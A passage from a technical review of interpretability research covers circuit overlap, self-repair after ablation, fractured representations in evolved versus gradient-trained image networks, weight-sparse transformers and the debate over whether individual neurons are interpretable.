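Mondorf and colleagues' method resembles a weight mask, but the switches act on individual activations. A switched-off activation takes its average value over examples of the task. The switches are trained to keep a small set of activations that still reproduces the full model's output probabilities. The researchers tested the method on four tiny transformers compiled from known programs. In three, it recovered every neuron in the known circuit, and in the fourth it reproduced the compiled model's behaviour.

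In the trained transformer, the circuits used between 13% (copying) and 39% of the activations. Most pairs of circuits had an IoU between 0.20 and 0.30. The circuits for reverse, swap and "shift", which moves the first symbol to the end, overlapped more, with IoUs of 0.36 to 0.42. Each of the three used about 16% of the activations, and two random sets of that size would have an IoU of about 0.09.

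Mondorf and colleagues also ran each circuit on the other tasks and scored its agreement with the full model from 0 to 1. The copy circuit scored 0.64 on the swap task, but only 0.01 on the symbols where copying and swapping give different answers. It was still copying, and it scored 0.64 overall because swapping leaves most of the string unchanged.

Circuits with many activations in common often could not do each other's tasks. The reverse and swap circuits had an IoU of 0.42, but the reverse circuit swapped only 1% of strings correctly and the swap circuit reversed only 27%. One circuit can also do another's task without the reverse being true. The echo circuit copied 83% of strings correctly, while the copy circuit echoed none.

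Combining circuits gave mixed evidence of modularity. The union of the repeat and reverse circuits could echo 78% of strings, although neither circuit alone managed more than 6%. Mondorf and colleagues take such results as a sign of some modularity. But the same union reversed only 10% of strings, even though it contains every activation in the reverse circuit, which reversed 96% by itself. Some of that loss may come from replacing the activations still switched off with their averages from the repeat task. Even so, if the reverse circuit were a separate module, it should not stop working when more of the network is switched back on.

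The circuit found depends heavily on which values replace the ablated activations. When Mondorf and colleagues used zeros instead of averages, the resulting copy circuit had an IoU of only 0.19 with the original copy circuit. The copy and swap circuits found with averages had an IoU of 0.37, so changing the ablation altered the circuit more than changing the task did.

### Self-repair after ablation

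Ablation can also mislead because later layers change their outputs when an earlier part of the network is removed. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) compared two measures of a layer's importance in a 7-billion-parameter language model completing factual statements. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the score of the model's preferred next word. The total effect is how much ablating the layer changes that score, including the effect of any resulting changes in later layers.

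In most layers, ablation did less damage than expected from the direct effect alone, even though it also removes input that later layers use. In one example, ablating the attention heads in layer 18 made those in layer 20 contribute more to the answer. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the preferred word's score, also lowered it less. At middle layers, these responses together offset about 70% of the loss. McGrath and colleagues trained this model without dropout, which researchers had suspected was the cause of such compensation.

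Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same effect for single attention heads on ordinary text. They define

self-repair = change in the correct word's score − change in the head's direct effect

If a head directly adds 0.5 to the score and ablating it lowers the score by 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Judged by the drop in score alone, the head looks less than half as important as its direct effect suggests. Self-repair varied widely from word to word, and sometimes ablating a useful head improved the prediction.

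Perhaps 30% of the repair came from a normalisation step that rescales the residual stream. Ablating a head usually shortens the residual stream vector, so the rescaling amplifies what is left.

A network can also compensate for an ablation without a backup component. Suppose an early component adds 1 to a score and a later neuron subtracts 70% of whatever that component adds, so together they add 0.3. Ablating the component removes the subtraction too, so the score falls by 0.3 instead of 1, even though no other component has replaced it. A true backup, which contributes nothing until the ablation, could result in the same drop, but the subtracting neuron is part of the intact network's computation.

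In October 2026, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, tried to tell these cases apart by turning a signal down gradually. They studied four language models that judged statements true or false. In each, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. They varied the signal in these neurons and measured the contribution E of each later neuron or direction:

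E = own + γλ

Here λ is 1 in the intact model, 0 when the signal no longer distinguishes true from false, and −1 when the signal takes the value for the opposite statement. "Own" is the part of the contribution that does not depend on that signal. The contribution of a backup that switches on would stay flat and then rise, whereas a neuron that always opposes the signal gives a straight line with a negative γ.

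Of 81 later directions, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three settings predicted the contribution at intermediate settings with a median error of 9% of each direction's range. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that apparent self-repair is the release of opposition that was already present.

This is good evidence about these directions, but Ahmad and colleagues chose them because their weights promote or suppress words about truth and falsity, and most of the results come from one narrow task. They also tested GPT-2's name-completing circuit, where seven of the ten heads they could test followed the same law. Rushing and Nanda, who looked at ordinary text, thought a single mechanism unlikely.

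That circuit shows how far ablation can understate a part's role. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports that removing its three main name-moving heads lowers the right name's lead over the wrong one by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight other heads compensate. The paper proposes removing the known heads first, then looking for components that have become important. This works if the investigator already knows which heads to remove. Otherwise they have to test combinations and can't work on one part at a time, as they could with the dials of Simon's clicking safe.

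Rushing and Nanda are less worried about how repair affects finding circuits, which only requires separating important components from unimportant ones. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, so partial repair will seldom change which ones are classed as important, although it may affect borderline cases.

### Measures that disagree about the same network

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, show how much the result depends on the size of the parts. They found circuits for six tasks in five language models, first with attention heads and whole MLP blocks as the parts, then with individual MLP neurons. Each circuit consisted of the parts that ranked in the top 10% for importance on at least half of the task's examples.

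With heads and blocks, a task's circuit typically covered 89% of the parts important for any one example, but ablating it lowered accuracy on the task by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit did. With neurons, ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy much more than ablating another task's did, but the circuit covered only about 4% of the neurons important for a typical example.

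Both results can be true of one network, because an MLP block contains thousands of neurons and two tasks can use different neurons in the same block. The network then looks entangled if we count shared blocks but modular if we count shared neurons.

The method of ranking parts also matters. Li and Subramani used two methods that estimate the effects of ablations without running every one. The circuits of heads and blocks that the two methods found for the same task had an average IoU of 0.23, while the circuits that one of the methods found for two different tasks had an average IoU of 0.56.

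An overlap figure therefore needs a comparison with repeated measurements of the same task. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) includes this comparison for the language model Gemma-3-12B. Circuits for any two text-judging tasks shared about half or more of their components. Circuits from two halves of one task's data overlapped at least as much, so sampling noise does not explain the sharing.

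However, a component shared by two tasks may not do the same job in both. *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (2026) points out that when the task changes, a shared attention head may respond to different facts or affect later components differently. Using learned features as the parts may not resolve this either, since Li and Subramani have preliminary evidence that circuits built from features also fail to be both consistent across examples and specific to a task.

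## Whether entanglement depends on how a network is trained

Csordás and colleagues' networks were fractured, in that they learned two adders where one would have been enough. But they were not very entangled, since removing one adder left the other almost intact. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, propose that conventional training tends to produce fracture and entanglement together, and that a different kind of search can largely avoid both. If so, entanglement comes partly from how networks are trained, not only from what they have to compute.

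### The fractured entangled representation hypothesis

Kumar and colleagues hypothesise that a network trained towards one fixed objective, typically by gradient descent, splits what it learns about a single concept into disconnected pieces and uses different pieces in different contexts. They also expect these pieces to become entangled with pieces of other concepts. In an image generator, for example, the neurons that change a person's hair colour might also change the foliage in the background.

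Kumar and colleagues call the opposite a unified factored representation. It is unified if the network computes each concept once and reuses the result, and factored if independent concepts don't interfere with each other. They present this as an ideal that real networks may only approach.

The proposed explanation for fracture is the order in which a network learns things. A language model is trained on arithmetic and calculus in the same run. Calculus requires some arithmetic, so a model that hasn't yet learned arithmetic well may develop a makeshift version that works only for calculus. Merging this version with general arithmetic later would be harder than learning arithmetic first.

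Kumar and colleagues suggest that polysemantic neurons and superposition probably result from fracture and entanglement. But features in Elhage and colleagues' toy networks shared dimensions because there were more features than dimensions, so fracture and entanglement can't be the whole explanation.

### Networks whose neurons can be drawn

Kumar and colleagues tested the idea on compositional pattern-producing networks (CPPNs), each of which draws one picture. A CPPN takes a pixel's x and y coordinates and its distance from the centre, and returns the pixel's hue, saturation and brightness. Running it on every pixel produces the picture, which shows everything the network does. Plotting a hidden neuron's activation at every pixel shows everything that neuron does. This isn't possible for a language model because it has far too many possible inputs.

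Visitors to a website called Picbreeder bred thousands of these networks. A visitor saw 15 pictures and picked favourites, and an algorithm called NEAT mutated and recombined the networks that had produced them. NEAT starts with small networks and occasionally adds neurons and connections. Visitors could continue from pictures that others had published, so a picture of a skull could emerge without anyone having set out to breed one.

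Neurons in a CPPN can use functions such as sines and bell curves, which make symmetry easy to build in. Suppose an early neuron computes

g(x) = 2e^(−x²) − 1

Since g(x) = g(−x), any later neuron that receives the horizontal position only through g has the same activation at x and −x. Changing the later weights can alter the picture but not its left-right symmetry. Another network could produce the same picture with separate neurons for each half, but changing one of its weights might alter only one side.

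Kumar and colleagues first tried to train the skull network's original architecture by gradient descent from random weights, but all three attempts got stuck. They then rewrote the network as an ordinary layered one that performs exactly the same computation, replaced its weights with random ones, and trained it for 100,000 steps to match every pixel of the evolved skull. The resulting picture looks identical to the evolved one. Since the layered architecture can also represent the evolved solution, any internal difference between the two networks comes from how each arrived at its weights.

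### Two ways to draw a skull

In the evolved network, left–right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists. Some neurons draw the overall shape, and others draw the eyes, nose or mouth. The layered version contains only 24 distinct neuron pictures, because many of its neurons just carry an earlier value forward.

The neuron pictures in the gradient-trained network are an asymmetric patchwork, with fine patterns that look nothing like a skull. The two sides become symmetric only at the output, after 12 layers.

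Kumar and colleagues also varied one weight at a time and redrew the picture. In the evolved network, one weight changes the height of the mouth, and another makes the skull wink. In the gradient-trained network, varying a single weight distorts the picture and almost always breaks its symmetry. Kumar and colleagues chose the weight sweeps in the paper to show both networks at their best, but they published all the others too. They found the same contrast for a butterfly and an apple. One weight in the evolved apple network swings the stem around the top of the apple, while weights that change the apple's size in the gradient-trained network also change the stem.

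Two results from Kumar and colleagues suggest that the gradient-trained network isn't just tidy in some other basis, as the network that returns a and b is. They looked at each layer along its principal components, the directions in which its activations vary most, and found the pictures slightly better organised but still far from the evolved network's. They also changed weights along random directions, which doesn't favour any basis, and only the evolved network's skull stayed symmetric.

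The random sweeps are a better test of unity than of factoring. Any mixture of symmetric patterns is symmetric, so a layer that contains only symmetric patterns should pass a sweep in any direction. But a random direction mixes many features, so it would disturb several parts at once even if the network kept them perfectly separate. The sweeps also don't rule out a symmetric skull in one set of directions and unrelated clutter in the rest. Kumar and colleagues saw something like this when they repeated the training with ordinary ReLU neurons. The neuron pictures contained skull shapes overlaid with erratic patterns that cancelled out by the end.

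Even if the contrast is as sharp as it looks, several things could have caused it. The evolved network grew from a small one, people chose its ancestors, and nobody gave it a target. Symmetry appeared between the 20th and 36th steps of the skull's ancestry, long before the picture looked like a skull, and people may have chosen those pictures because they like symmetry. Kumar and colleagues don't blame gradient descent itself. They cite an earlier experiment in which NEAT, given Picbreeder images as fixed targets, produced networks with more neurons and connections than the originals. This suggests that having a target matters more than the choice of algorithm, although a larger network isn't necessarily fractured. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) describes a rebuilt Picbreeder in which AI models choose the pictures. That could help isolate the role of human taste,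 but the project's aim was to recreate the conditions of the original search, not the quality of its representations.

Entanglement also depends on architecture. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) reports that gradient descent finds compositional solutions in the Picbreeder setting, but only within a narrow range of depths and connection densities. Gradient descent therefore doesn't always produce fractured representations, even when the target is a single fixed image.

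### From one picture to a language model

Kumar and colleagues use a CPPN's picture as an analogy for everything a large model can do, with each pixel representing one input. The comparison shows that perfect outputs don't guarantee orderly internals, but it doesn't establish how often large models have disorderly ones.

The skull network was trained on only one skull, which is one reason for caution. Its training data never included a skull with a wider mouth, so it had no evidence that mouth size is a separate property. Training on many faces provides that kind of evidence. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that training on more and more skulls might unify the representation, or might only produce more fracture with a lower loss. They leave the experiment to future work.

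For large models, Kumar and colleagues rely mostly on inconsistent behaviour. GPT-3 correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers in all three trials, but answered ten for three chickens, two ducks and four geese every time. They call this clear evidence that GPT-3 used different algorithms for different objects. But GPT-3 could also have had one adder and failed to pass it the right numbers when the objects were animals, which is the routing problem that Csordás and colleagues suspected in their networks. GPT-4 no longer made the mistake, but that doesn't settle the matter either, since the gradient-trained skull is also correct everywhere.

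Evidence from inside a model is more useful. Kumar and colleagues cite a transformer trained on moves from the board game Othello, which investigators found tracked the board with many narrow rules. One rule applied only if a particular move had just been played and two particular squares were occupied. A player would use one rule for the whole board. This looks like real fracture, though the model was trained on a single game.

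### Rewarding regular representations

A loss that scores only outputs gives the two skull networks the same score. Thomas (2025) goes further in *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II*, arguing from theory, without experiments, that training for predictive accuracy systematically produces fractured and entangled representations. Equal scores alone wouldn't make training favour the entangled solution, but training might favour it if entangled solutions are far more numerous, as Adler and colleagues suggested for their overlapping codes.

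A group including two of Kumar's co-authors, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, later changed the loss. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, train a second network alongside the main one and call it a unified factored organizer. It is an autoencoder, a network that squeezes its input through a narrow layer and then tries to rebuild it. In one version, the input is a hidden neuron's whole picture, which has 65,536 pixels, and the narrow layer has two units. The main network minimises

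total loss = task loss + λ · (average squared error of the rebuilt activations)

The factor λ starts at zero so that the main network can begin to learn its task before the extra pressure sets in. Sheppard and colleagues also rescale each neuron's activations to the same mean and variance, because otherwise the main network could reduce the error just by shrinking its activations.

An autoencoder trained on every activation might learn to rebuild the irregular ones. To prevent this, Sheppard and colleagues train it only on the quarter of each picture that it already rebuilds best. The main network can then lower the error on the rest only by making its activations more regular.

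In the successful runs, a network trained with the organizer to draw the Picbreeder butterfly had more symmetric neuron pictures than one trained without it. Sheppard and colleagues judged this improvement by eye. The results varied with the random starting point, and the networks drew the butterfly's small body slightly less accurately. The extra term rewards pictures that are easy to compress, which isn't the same as giving each concept its own neurons. The version that compresses each neuron's picture produced many redundant neurons, so its representation is more regular but not obviously more factored.

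The measurements were clearer for a small transformer learning division modulo 97. It trained on half of the 9,312 possible problems and fitted them quickly, but took much longer to solve the other half, a delay that researchers call grokking. With weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, the median run needed 98,000 steps to reach 99% accuracy on the unseen problems. Adding an organizer that compresses individual attention connections reduced this to 8,000. Without weight decay, the median was 1,255,000 steps without the organizer and 11,000 with it, although two of the eight runs with the organizer never reached 99%.

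Part of the gain comes from having any such bottleneck. In a version that compresses a layer's attention weights one problem at a time, the median was 13,000 steps with a trained autoencoder and 33,000 with a fixed random one. The step counts leave out the computation needed to run the organizer. The speed-up is good evidence that pressure towards regular activity can help a network generalise, but a transformer with regular activity need not be modular. Scaling up will also be difficult, because the version that compresses single neurons needs a fixed slot for every possible input.

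### Forcing most weights to zero

Other researchers train networks specifically to have separable parts. In 2023, Ziming Liu, Eric Gan and Max Tegmark introduced brain-inspired modular training, which gives every neuron a position in space and penalises each connection according to its strength and length. Neurons that work together then tend to end up close together, and in small networks the method produced modules visible in a drawing of the connections.

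In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained transformer language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and zeroed the rest. The share they kept started at 100% and gradually fell, to about one in a thousand in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has so few connections that the model can't easily spread a concept over many neurons.

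To see whether sparsity separated the models' functions, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two next tokens. For each task, they trained on-off switches, much like the weight masks used to measure modularity, to find the smallest circuit that still performed well. The switches act on single neurons, attention channels, and reads from and writes to the residual stream. A switched-off unit takes its average activation over the training data. Measured by number of connections, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same overall loss.

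One task is to close a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 units and nine connections. In the first layer, one neuron responds to either kind of mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string. The circuit's two neurons and two attention channels have only 41 connections in total to the rest of the model, so someone could plausibly work out everything they do.

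A second circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages the detector's output over all the preceding tokens and compares the average with a threshold. Two opening brackets give an average of 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.02 over 100, so if this account is right, the model should treat a long nested list as flat. Gao and colleagues confirmed that the full, unpruned model does this. Correctly predicting a failure on new inputs supports the explanation much more strongly than a low loss on the original task does.

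Tracing this circuit without knowing the task would be much harder. Its six channels have 283 connections to the rest of the model, and the parts left out of the simplified account have another 1,217. In circuits for more complex tasks, some concepts are still spread over several units that also have other functions.

Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. At a fixed total size, making a model sparser simplifies its circuits but worsens its predictions. Making the model wider while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both, but Gao and colleagues have had difficulty going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability. They consider sparse models unlikely ever to match the most capable dense ones. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits*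 (2025) acknowledges that large parts of the computation remain unexplained even in the small models they trained.

### Are the small circuits real?

A small circuit is useful only if the full model computes its answer the same way. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, trained similar models on simple stories. Their circuits were also smaller than a dense model's, clearly on two tasks and less so on a third. But the same pruning method found a circuit for a nonsense task, in which the right next word was "when" after a female name and "is" after a male one. About 30 units were enough for over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 for choosing "she" or "he". The model had no reason to learn the nonsense rule, so the pruning must have built this circuit from parts that do other things.

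Some units also changed their meaning when Drori removed the rest of the network. One unit distinguished questions from statements in the pruned model but not in the full one. In another test, Drori pruned a model on sentences with two names of opposite gender, where the right pronoun matched the first name. A circuit can choose correctly on these sentences by picking the opposite of the second name's gender. When both names had the same gender, the full model still gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81, but many of the pruned circuits gave it almost no probability.

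Drori set removed units to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their average values. Zeroing produced smaller circuits, but Drori suspects that averages would have produced more faithful ones. The results are evidence against the pruning method, not against sparse training. They still make the 16-fold figure a weaker measure of separability, because pruning for a small circuit and a low loss can select a circuit that the full model never uses.

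Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoid this problem by testing individual weights in the full model, without choosing a task. They remove one weight and find where in a large body of text the model's predictions change. A language model then writes short rules for when the weight matters, such as "the current token is 'import' or 'from'". To test a rule, they restore the weight only where the rule applies:

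recovery = 1 − (loss with the weight restored there − original loss) / (loss with the weight removed − original loss)

If removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0004, and restoring it where the rule applies reduces that rise to 0.00004, the recovery is 0.9. For a good rule, restoring the weight where the rule applies must recover at least 0.75 of the effect, and restoring it everywhere else must recover no more than 0.25. The rule must also apply to no more than half of the text and keep working on new text.

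Most of the nonzero weights in the sparse models failed this test. In one of Gao and colleagues' models, 15% had a reliable rule. In Drori's sparse model, 9.6% did, compared with 1.5% in a dense model with the same architecture and training text. The share was 0.4% in Pythia-70m, another dense model. The comparison between Drori's two models is the most informative because it isolates the effect of sparse training fairly well. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's rules describe only when a weight matters, not what it does. They also refer only to nearby tokens, so some of the remaining weights may have explanations that these rules cannot express.

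### Using a sparse model to explain a dense one

Sparse training can make a network less entangled, but it produces a different network from the dense one that people may want to explain. The two skull networks have very different neurons despite their identical outputs, so a sparse model that behaves like a dense one may also compute its answers differently.

Gao and colleagues have some evidence that their sparse and dense models work alike. Dense models of similar ability also made errors on long nested lists, which suggests that they too average over the text, although other methods could also fail on long lists. To link the models more directly, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with "bridges", which translate between its activations and those of an existing dense model before every attention and MLP block. They trained both to reproduce the dense model's predictions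 even when part of the computation ran in one model and the rest in the other.

They then changed the sparse model's channel for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A similar change to a channel that predicts whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. These preliminary results show that the bridges can find directions in the dense model that influence a chosen behaviour, but not that the dense model computes the behaviour with the sparse model's few connections or uses those directions only for that behaviour.

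## Whether single neurons are already usable parts

Sparse training makes neurons easier to interpret by changing the network. In 2026, several researchers argued that this is unnecessary because most neurons in ordinary networks are already interpretable. Earlier evidence suggested otherwise. In 2023, OpenAI used GPT-4 to write short explanations of the neurons in GPT-2. According to the blog post *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity*, the explanations captured more than half of the variance for only 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons. That year, Anthropic researchers also scored the neurons of a one-layer language model from 0 to 14 for interpretability, and the median neuron scored 0.

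Nick Cammarata started the OpenAI project and now works at Goodfire, an interpretability company. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that such results came mostly from weak tools and older architectures, and that researchers can study a network's own neurons without first untangling them.

The dispute involves three easily confused claims: that people can describe what most neurons do, that only a few neurons matter on any one input, and that the network is modular. Each claim needs separate evidence. In the multiplying network, for example, anyone can describe the two squaring units in a few words, but both matter on nearly every input, and changing either one makes the product wrong.

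### What a gated neuron reads and writes

The neurons in most current language models are slightly more complicated than the ones in the toy networks. Each computes two weighted sums of the residual stream vector x and multiplies them, after passing one through a nonlinear function called SiLU:

activation = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)  
output = activation × w

The vector g controls the gate. SiLU(z) is z/(1 + e^(−z)), which is close to z when z is large and positive and close to zero when z is large and negative. If g · x is 2 and u · x is 3, the gate is open and the activation is about 5.3. If g · x is −6 and u · x is still 3, the gate is almost shut and the activation is about −0.04.

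The neuron then adds w, multiplied by the activation, to the residual stream. Because w doesn't change after training, the neuron writes along the same line for every text. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) therefore treats a neuron as a steering vector (a vector added to a model's activations to change its behaviour) that the context switches on.

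An activation can also be strongly negative. If the gate's pre-activation is 2 and u · x is −3, the activation is about −5.3, so the neuron adds about −5.3w. Different texts may cause the positive and negative activations, so Cammarata counts the two signs separately and calls them poles. This affects how to read the headline figures, because a neuron may have two jobs even if each pole has only one.

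### Two textbook cases reconsidered

The standard example of a polysemantic neuron is neuron 4e:55 in the image classifier InceptionV1, which responds strongly to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers used to study such neurons by synthesising an image that activated them as strongly as possible. The synthesis could take shortcuts, and whiskers and fur appeared in the images because the training data contained so many cats and dogs.

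*推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a Chinese press report (高, 2026), describes how Cammarata's team re-examined the neuron. They kept the synthesis close to the activations that real images produce, and also looked for what drives the neuron's activation most negative. They concluded that it detects V shapes. Foxes' pointed faces, flames and the V-shaped spray from a fireboat all activate it, while balls and wheels have the opposite effect. Flames are neither cats nor cars, so "V shapes" is more than a new label for those two categories.

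Cammarata also reinterprets the circuit that introduced superposition to the field. Cammarata and Chris Olah found it in 2019 in InceptionV1, where a car feature feeds into a group of neurons that seemed to detect dogs. The two researchers originally thought the network was storing the car signal among unrelated neurons so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination. According to 高, tracing and ablation showed that the "dog" neurons detect whether an object is symmetrical and facing the camera, information that the circuits for classifying cars and dogs both use.

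Many neurons in InceptionV1's last layer still looked like arbitrary mixtures. Cammarata retrained the model with later architectural improvements designed to help deep layers learn, keeping its size and training data the same. Afterward, 99–100% of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller ones used broader categories, such as a single neuron for many kinds of car, but didn't combine unrelated things.

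高 describes a harsher test in which Cammarata cut one layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. All ten neurons were interpretable. One of them, which detected curves and loops, replaced ten earlier detectors for curves at different angles.

A difference in tasks may explain why these results seem to conflict with those from the toy networks in which neurons served many unrelated functions. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's network had to compute 100 independent functions, and no broader category could replace several of them. A vision network, by contrast, can replace ten curve detectors with one and lose only some detail. Cammarata's experiments therefore suggest that superposition explains these image models poorly, but they don't show that neurons never serve unrelated functions.

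In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about language models from theory. She expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is much greater, but not in the MLP neurons, because superposition everywhere would create too much interference. If she is right, Turner and colleagues' interference weights are compatible with readable neurons. The harmful link from "IN" to "utions", for example, runs through the residual stream without involving any neuron. But the links between neurons also pass through the residual stream, so they could be noisy even if every neuron had a clear function.

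### Recursive generalization

Cammarata's alternative explanation for most apparent polysemanticity is recursive generalization. During training, a neuron starts to detect things close to what it already detects, then things close to those. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then the word "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron might think it detected two unrelated things.

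The two explanations differ on which things should share a neuron. Under superposition, features that rarely occur together are more likely to share one, even if they are otherwise unrelated. Under recursive generalization, a neuron should respond to a chain of related things, each added because it resembled something already there. Cammarata reports finding such chains wherever he has looked, including in the least legible neurons of an InceptionV1 retrained with its original architecture.

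One difficulty is that people are good at finding connections after the fact. 高 illustrates the idea with a neuron that first responds to rapeseed flowers, then to other yellow things, round things and dogs in flower fields, and eventually to broccoli. A chain that loose could connect almost any two objects. Watching a neuron acquire its offshoots during training gives better evidence than explaining the finished neuron, because the order in which they appear can contradict a proposed chain. Predicting the next offshoot before it appears would be better still.

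If one neuron detects both rapeseed and broccoli, ablating it affects the detection of both, even if recursive generalization correctly explains how it came to combine them. Recursive generalization is also not the only alternative to superposition. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* lists three other ways a neuron can look polysemantic. The features may be at right angles to each other but not lined up with the neurons, as in the network that returns a and b. The network may represent features nonlinearly, or it may compose its representations without using features at all.

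### What counts as one job

Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, although many of these also respond to a few closely related things. Roughly 7% do two related jobs, and Cammarata's team does not yet understand the remaining 2–4%. If a neuron's two poles were independent, about 81% of neurons would have one main job at each pole.

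The estimate depends on how many of a neuron's weaker activations an investigator includes. One neuron responds most strongly to Donald Trump and more weakly to MAGA hats and people connected with him. A neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Counting only strong activations, Cammarata estimates that closer to 97% of poles are not arbitrary mixtures, though from relatively small samples.

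The definition of a "strong" activation also matters. Suppose a neuron's activation can reach 10 but exceeds 5 on only one token in 100,000. A rater who examines the top 1% of tokens will see a thousand times as many as a rater who examines only those above 5, and nearly all of the extra tokens will activate the neuron weakly. Cammarata prefers to set the threshold by each neuron's own range, but percentiles are more common in the field.

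The audit also requires deciding what counts as one job, since two closely related idioms in different languages could count as one or two. The tool used in the audit wrongly marked some of the Titanic neuron's activations as unrelated because it looked only at the preceding text, when the neuron was often detecting that "boat" was about to come next. Cammarata treats the percentage as a rough indication and thinks it matters more why things share a neuron.

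Focusing on strong activations needs a separate justification, because they also look easy to interpret under superposition, as they did in Elhage and colleagues' toy networks. That justification depends on whether the network can work without the weak activations.

### How many neurons matter at once

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested whether single neurons are usable parts in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Many of the model's MLP neurons belong to separate blocks called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. On every token, Tigges and colleagues set the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts to zero, and the loss rose by only 2.9%.

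So the weak activations mattered little on average, even though there were many of them. This supports judging a neuron mainly by its strong activations. But an average can hide large errors on rare kinds of text, and the test left out one expert that processes every token.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, November 2026) extended the test to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. The study allowed loss to rise by up to 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model had to keep on each token. Seventeen of the models were dense, meaning every token goes through the whole of each MLP.

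In all four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed on each token still rose about 20-fold.

| Dense family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
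| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

For someone trying to explain a prediction, the number of active neurons matters more than their share of the network. A person can't check 286,000 neurons for every token, even if a million others are idle. The figures may be higher than necessary, because the method keeps the neurons with the strongest activations rather than those with the largest effect on the output. Still, they show that a sparse network can have far too many active neurons for a person to examine.

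The choice of model also made Tigges and colleagues' result look better than it would with another model. When inneratom-ai counted the expert that processes every token, the same rule kept about 18% of the active neurons in their model. Ranking all the neurons together reduced this to 12%, still more than the original 7.8%.

Routing can also make neurons look more specialised than they are. In two mixture-of-experts models, the experts' neurons looked unusually selective only on the tokens the router sent them, and they looked almost as selective when an ordinary clustering algorithm grouped the same tokens instead. Much of their apparent selectivity therefore came from how the router sorted the tokens. This may not be true of Tigges and colleagues' model, where routing depends much less on the token's identity.

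### Small circuits for narrow questions

Far fewer neurons can be enough for a single behaviour. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for the neurons that Llama 3.1 8B uses to make verbs agree with their subjects. For example, "The secretaries near the cars" takes "have", not "has". For each type of sentence, they ranked the neurons on 300 pairs of sentences that differed in grammatical number, then tested the top-ranked ones on 40 new pairs.

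They measured the model's preference m, which is the score of the right verb minus the score of the wrong one. Then

faithfulness = (m with only the circuit − m with nothing) / (m with the full model − m with nothing)

"Nothing" means that every unit takes its average value. Completeness uses the same formula, but with only the circuit removed. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, somewhat confusingly, a completeness of 0. If the full model prefers the right verb by 4 points, the circuit alone by 3.6, the model without the circuit by 0.2, and the model with every unit averaged by 0, then the faithfulness is 0.9 and the completeness is 0.05.

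About 100 neurons were enough to control the model's choice of verb, and about 200 gave nearly perfect scores on both measures. Circuits built from the features of sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations in terms of learned directions, were about as small. Earlier studies had found neurons much worse, partly because they used the MLP's output instead of the neurons' activations. The output is the sum of all the neurons' contributions, so its coordinates don't correspond to single neurons. Switching to activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

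The rest of the gap depended on how Arora and colleagues ranked the units. Neurons still did somewhat worse than learned features with integrated gradients, a standard method that averages a unit's estimated effect over several steps between the two sentences. The gap closed when they switched to RelP, which replaces the model's nonlinear operations with linear approximations and needs only one backward pass. They used the approximation only to choose neurons and tested the resulting circuits in the original model.

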